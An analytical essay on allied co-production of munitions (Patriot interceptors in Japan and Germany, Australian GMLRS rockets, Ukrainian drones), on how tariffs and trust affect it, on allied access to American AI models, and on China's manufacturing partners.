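Since 2024, Britain and Australia have not needed American licences for much of their defence trade with the United States, but the exemption excludes some sensitive technologies. Partners can also have their own export rules. Japan had to relax its rules in 2023 before it could send Japanese-made Patriot missiles to the United States.

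### Patriots in Japan and Germany

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries builds about 30 Patriot interceptors a year in Japan, while Lockheed Martin made about 620 in the United States in 2025. Kommersant (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg report from December, says Japan asked several times to make more and the United States refused. Xinhua reports that the United States controls how many Japan makes, what happens to any surplus, and the supply of parts.

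The main obstacle was the seeker, which Boeing makes. Until Boeing can make more, a bigger Japanese assembly line would change who gets Patriots without increasing the world's supply. Doubling Japan's output would have taken about 30 more seekers a year, enough for 5 percent of American production, and even this was apparently too many. After Japan paused assembly to work on a new fighter, Washington had also withdrawn its guarantee to supply Japan with seekers.

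Boeing now has a large contract to expand seeker production, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing to accelerate PAC-3 MSE seeker output* (2026). If Boeing succeeds, Japan's request may become easier to grant. The United States has been more willing to share other missiles. In October it agreed that Japan would assemble AMRAAM air-to-air missiles, according to Newdick's *Japan To Assemble AMRAAM Missiles As U.S. Moves To Dramatically Boost AIM-120* (2026).

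Germany's prospects are less clear. In September 2026 it signed an agreement to make scarce munitions when American firms can't keep up. The missile company MBDA already makes an older type of Patriot interceptor there, and Germany's defence minister said its plant at Schrobenhausen would start making the newest type by the end of the year (Sprenger (2026), in *Germany, US to expand shared production of Patriot interceptors, strike missiles*). But a month later, a Lockheed executive was still discussing what the company would do "if" it explored production in Germany, and named Diehl, not MBDA, as the likely partner (Sprenger (2026), in *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe*). Germany may therefore still be making none of the newest interceptors.

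### Australian rockets and Ukrainian drones

Australia has gone further with GMLRS, the guided rocket that American factories produce by the thousand. It started with a small plant in South Australia that assembles rockets from American parts. In 2024 the Australian government announced a factory able to make up to 4,000 rockets a year from 2029, which it said was more than a quarter of world production at the time. Australia's 2025 co-production agreement with the United States also covers 155 mm shells, and the West Point officers want a similar agreement for drones. Australia still needs rocket motors and will be short of them if it must rely on the same few American suppliers.

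Ukrainian drone technology moves in the other direction, from Ukraine to its partners. Ukraine has the designs and combat experience, while its partners have money and factories that Russia is less likely to bomb. Britain announced in late 2025 that it would build a Ukrainian interceptor drone, Octopus, with a goal of about 2,000 a month. A year's output at that rate would be roughly a quarter of the 100,000 interceptors Ukraine said it had built in a year. A German-Ukrainian venture, Quantum Frontline Industries, planned to make 10,000 drones of another type a year, which is less than Ukraine's total drone output in a single day.

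Both numbers are targets, and foreign plants have particular trouble keeping drone designs current. If a Ukrainian workshop changes its drone's radio every few weeks, a British factory building the same drone has to change too, and may need new approvals. Permission to update the design without renegotiating the licence could matter more than extra floor space.

### Tariffs and scarce missiles

The refusal to Japan shows why an ally might hesitate to pay for an American weapons production line. The ally would need the line most in a crisis, when the United States would also want its output or parts. European governments have the same worry, having sent much of their Patriot stock to Ukraine. Giangreco (2026), in *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*, reports that demand for the interceptors far exceeds supply. Replacing the missiles used against Iran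 will take years, so competition for supplies won't end soon.

Tariffs make co-production more expensive because a part may cross several borders before it reaches the finished weapon. Governments can exempt military goods, but this may not help a small supplier that sells mainly to civilian customers. Tariffs also cause political damage. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *America alone can’t match China. With allies, it just might* (2025), Campbell and Doshi note that India's prime minister visited China for the first time in seven years soon after the United States imposed high tariffs on India.

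Doshi lists other reasons for allies to doubt the United States. President Trump has threatened to seize territory from a NATO member, suggested withdrawing troops from Germany and been reluctant to support Japan against Chinese economic pressure. Doshi still argues that trust can recover, because the alliances survived the Vietnam War and the invasion of Iraq. Trust may recover, but missile plants take years to build. If war starts before then, governments that waited for trust to return before investing will not have those plants.

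Freymann and Halem (2025) argue in *The Arsenal of Democracy* that deterrence of China is weakening because American and allied industry produces slowly, not because of a lack of innovation. If they are right, these disputes are a military problem as well as a diplomatic one.

### Access to AI models

Transformative AI would make allied factories more valuable and more dependent on American models. Suppose AI lets any country with access double its manufacturing in a year. The widest coalition in the first table would gain $2.9 trillion of output if the United States kept its models to itself, and $8.2 trillion if it shared them with its allies. The United States would therefore have a strong reason to share them.

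That reason would weaken with time. The partners produce 64 percent of the coalition's output today. If American output doubled every year while theirs stayed flat, their share would fall to 47 percent after one year and 18 percent after three. Allies would get better terms by negotiating before the growth began.

Urbanski thinks Europe will not produce world-class AI models in the foreseeable future and worries that the Pentagon could cut off access to American ones. A robotics industry would then give Europe leverage to negotiate, for example, for the right to build air-defence systems locally. But Germany installed only about 27,000 industrial robots in 2024, and European robots need Chinese magnets. Europe already has better leverage through the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. The United States needs those machines to keep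 its lead in AI.

An American supplier could switch off a model far faster than it could stop shipping seekers. Allies could reduce this risk by running a copy in their own data centres, but American companies might refuse for fear of theft. Allies could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep using. The leading Chinese models are open-weight and up to 50 times cheaper than American ones, according to Urbanski. Using them would free allied factories from American control, but allies would have to trust software from the country they were arming against.

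Doshi proposes a broader deal in which allies invest in American industry and get access to American technology and markets. If the United States also offered access to AI, it could attach more conditions, such as requiring allies to remove Chinese parts or fill American orders first. Allies that had watched Japan's Patriot negotiations would probably want guaranteed access in writing, and a way to keep their factories running if the guarantee failed.

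### China's partners

China's partners add little to its manufacturing output. Russia, Iran and Belarus together have about $380 billion of manufacturing value added, 8 percent of China's total. Aris (2026), in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing*, describes China and Russia as the dominant suppliers of the tools of war, but China accounts for nearly all of the two countries' manufacturing by value.

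The partners matter more for particular goods. North Korea may have supplied up to 40 percent of Russia's artillery shells, according to the Modern War Institute. Both countries inherited Soviet calibres, so Russian guns can fire North Korean shells. Iran first sent Russia 200 to 600 Shahed-type drones a month, then helped it set up a plant that can make more than 5,000 a month. The plant is also an example of co-production, and it has raised output far more than the Patriot line in Japan has.

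Russian drones also depend on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, which lets China influence Russia's war without sending troops. Ukraine buys many of the same parts, so China could hurt either side by restricting sales. In a war with the United States, China could get Russian oil, gas and metals overland, where the US Navy couldn't stop them. Russia might also have shells and explosives to spare, but only if it weren't fighting a war of its own.
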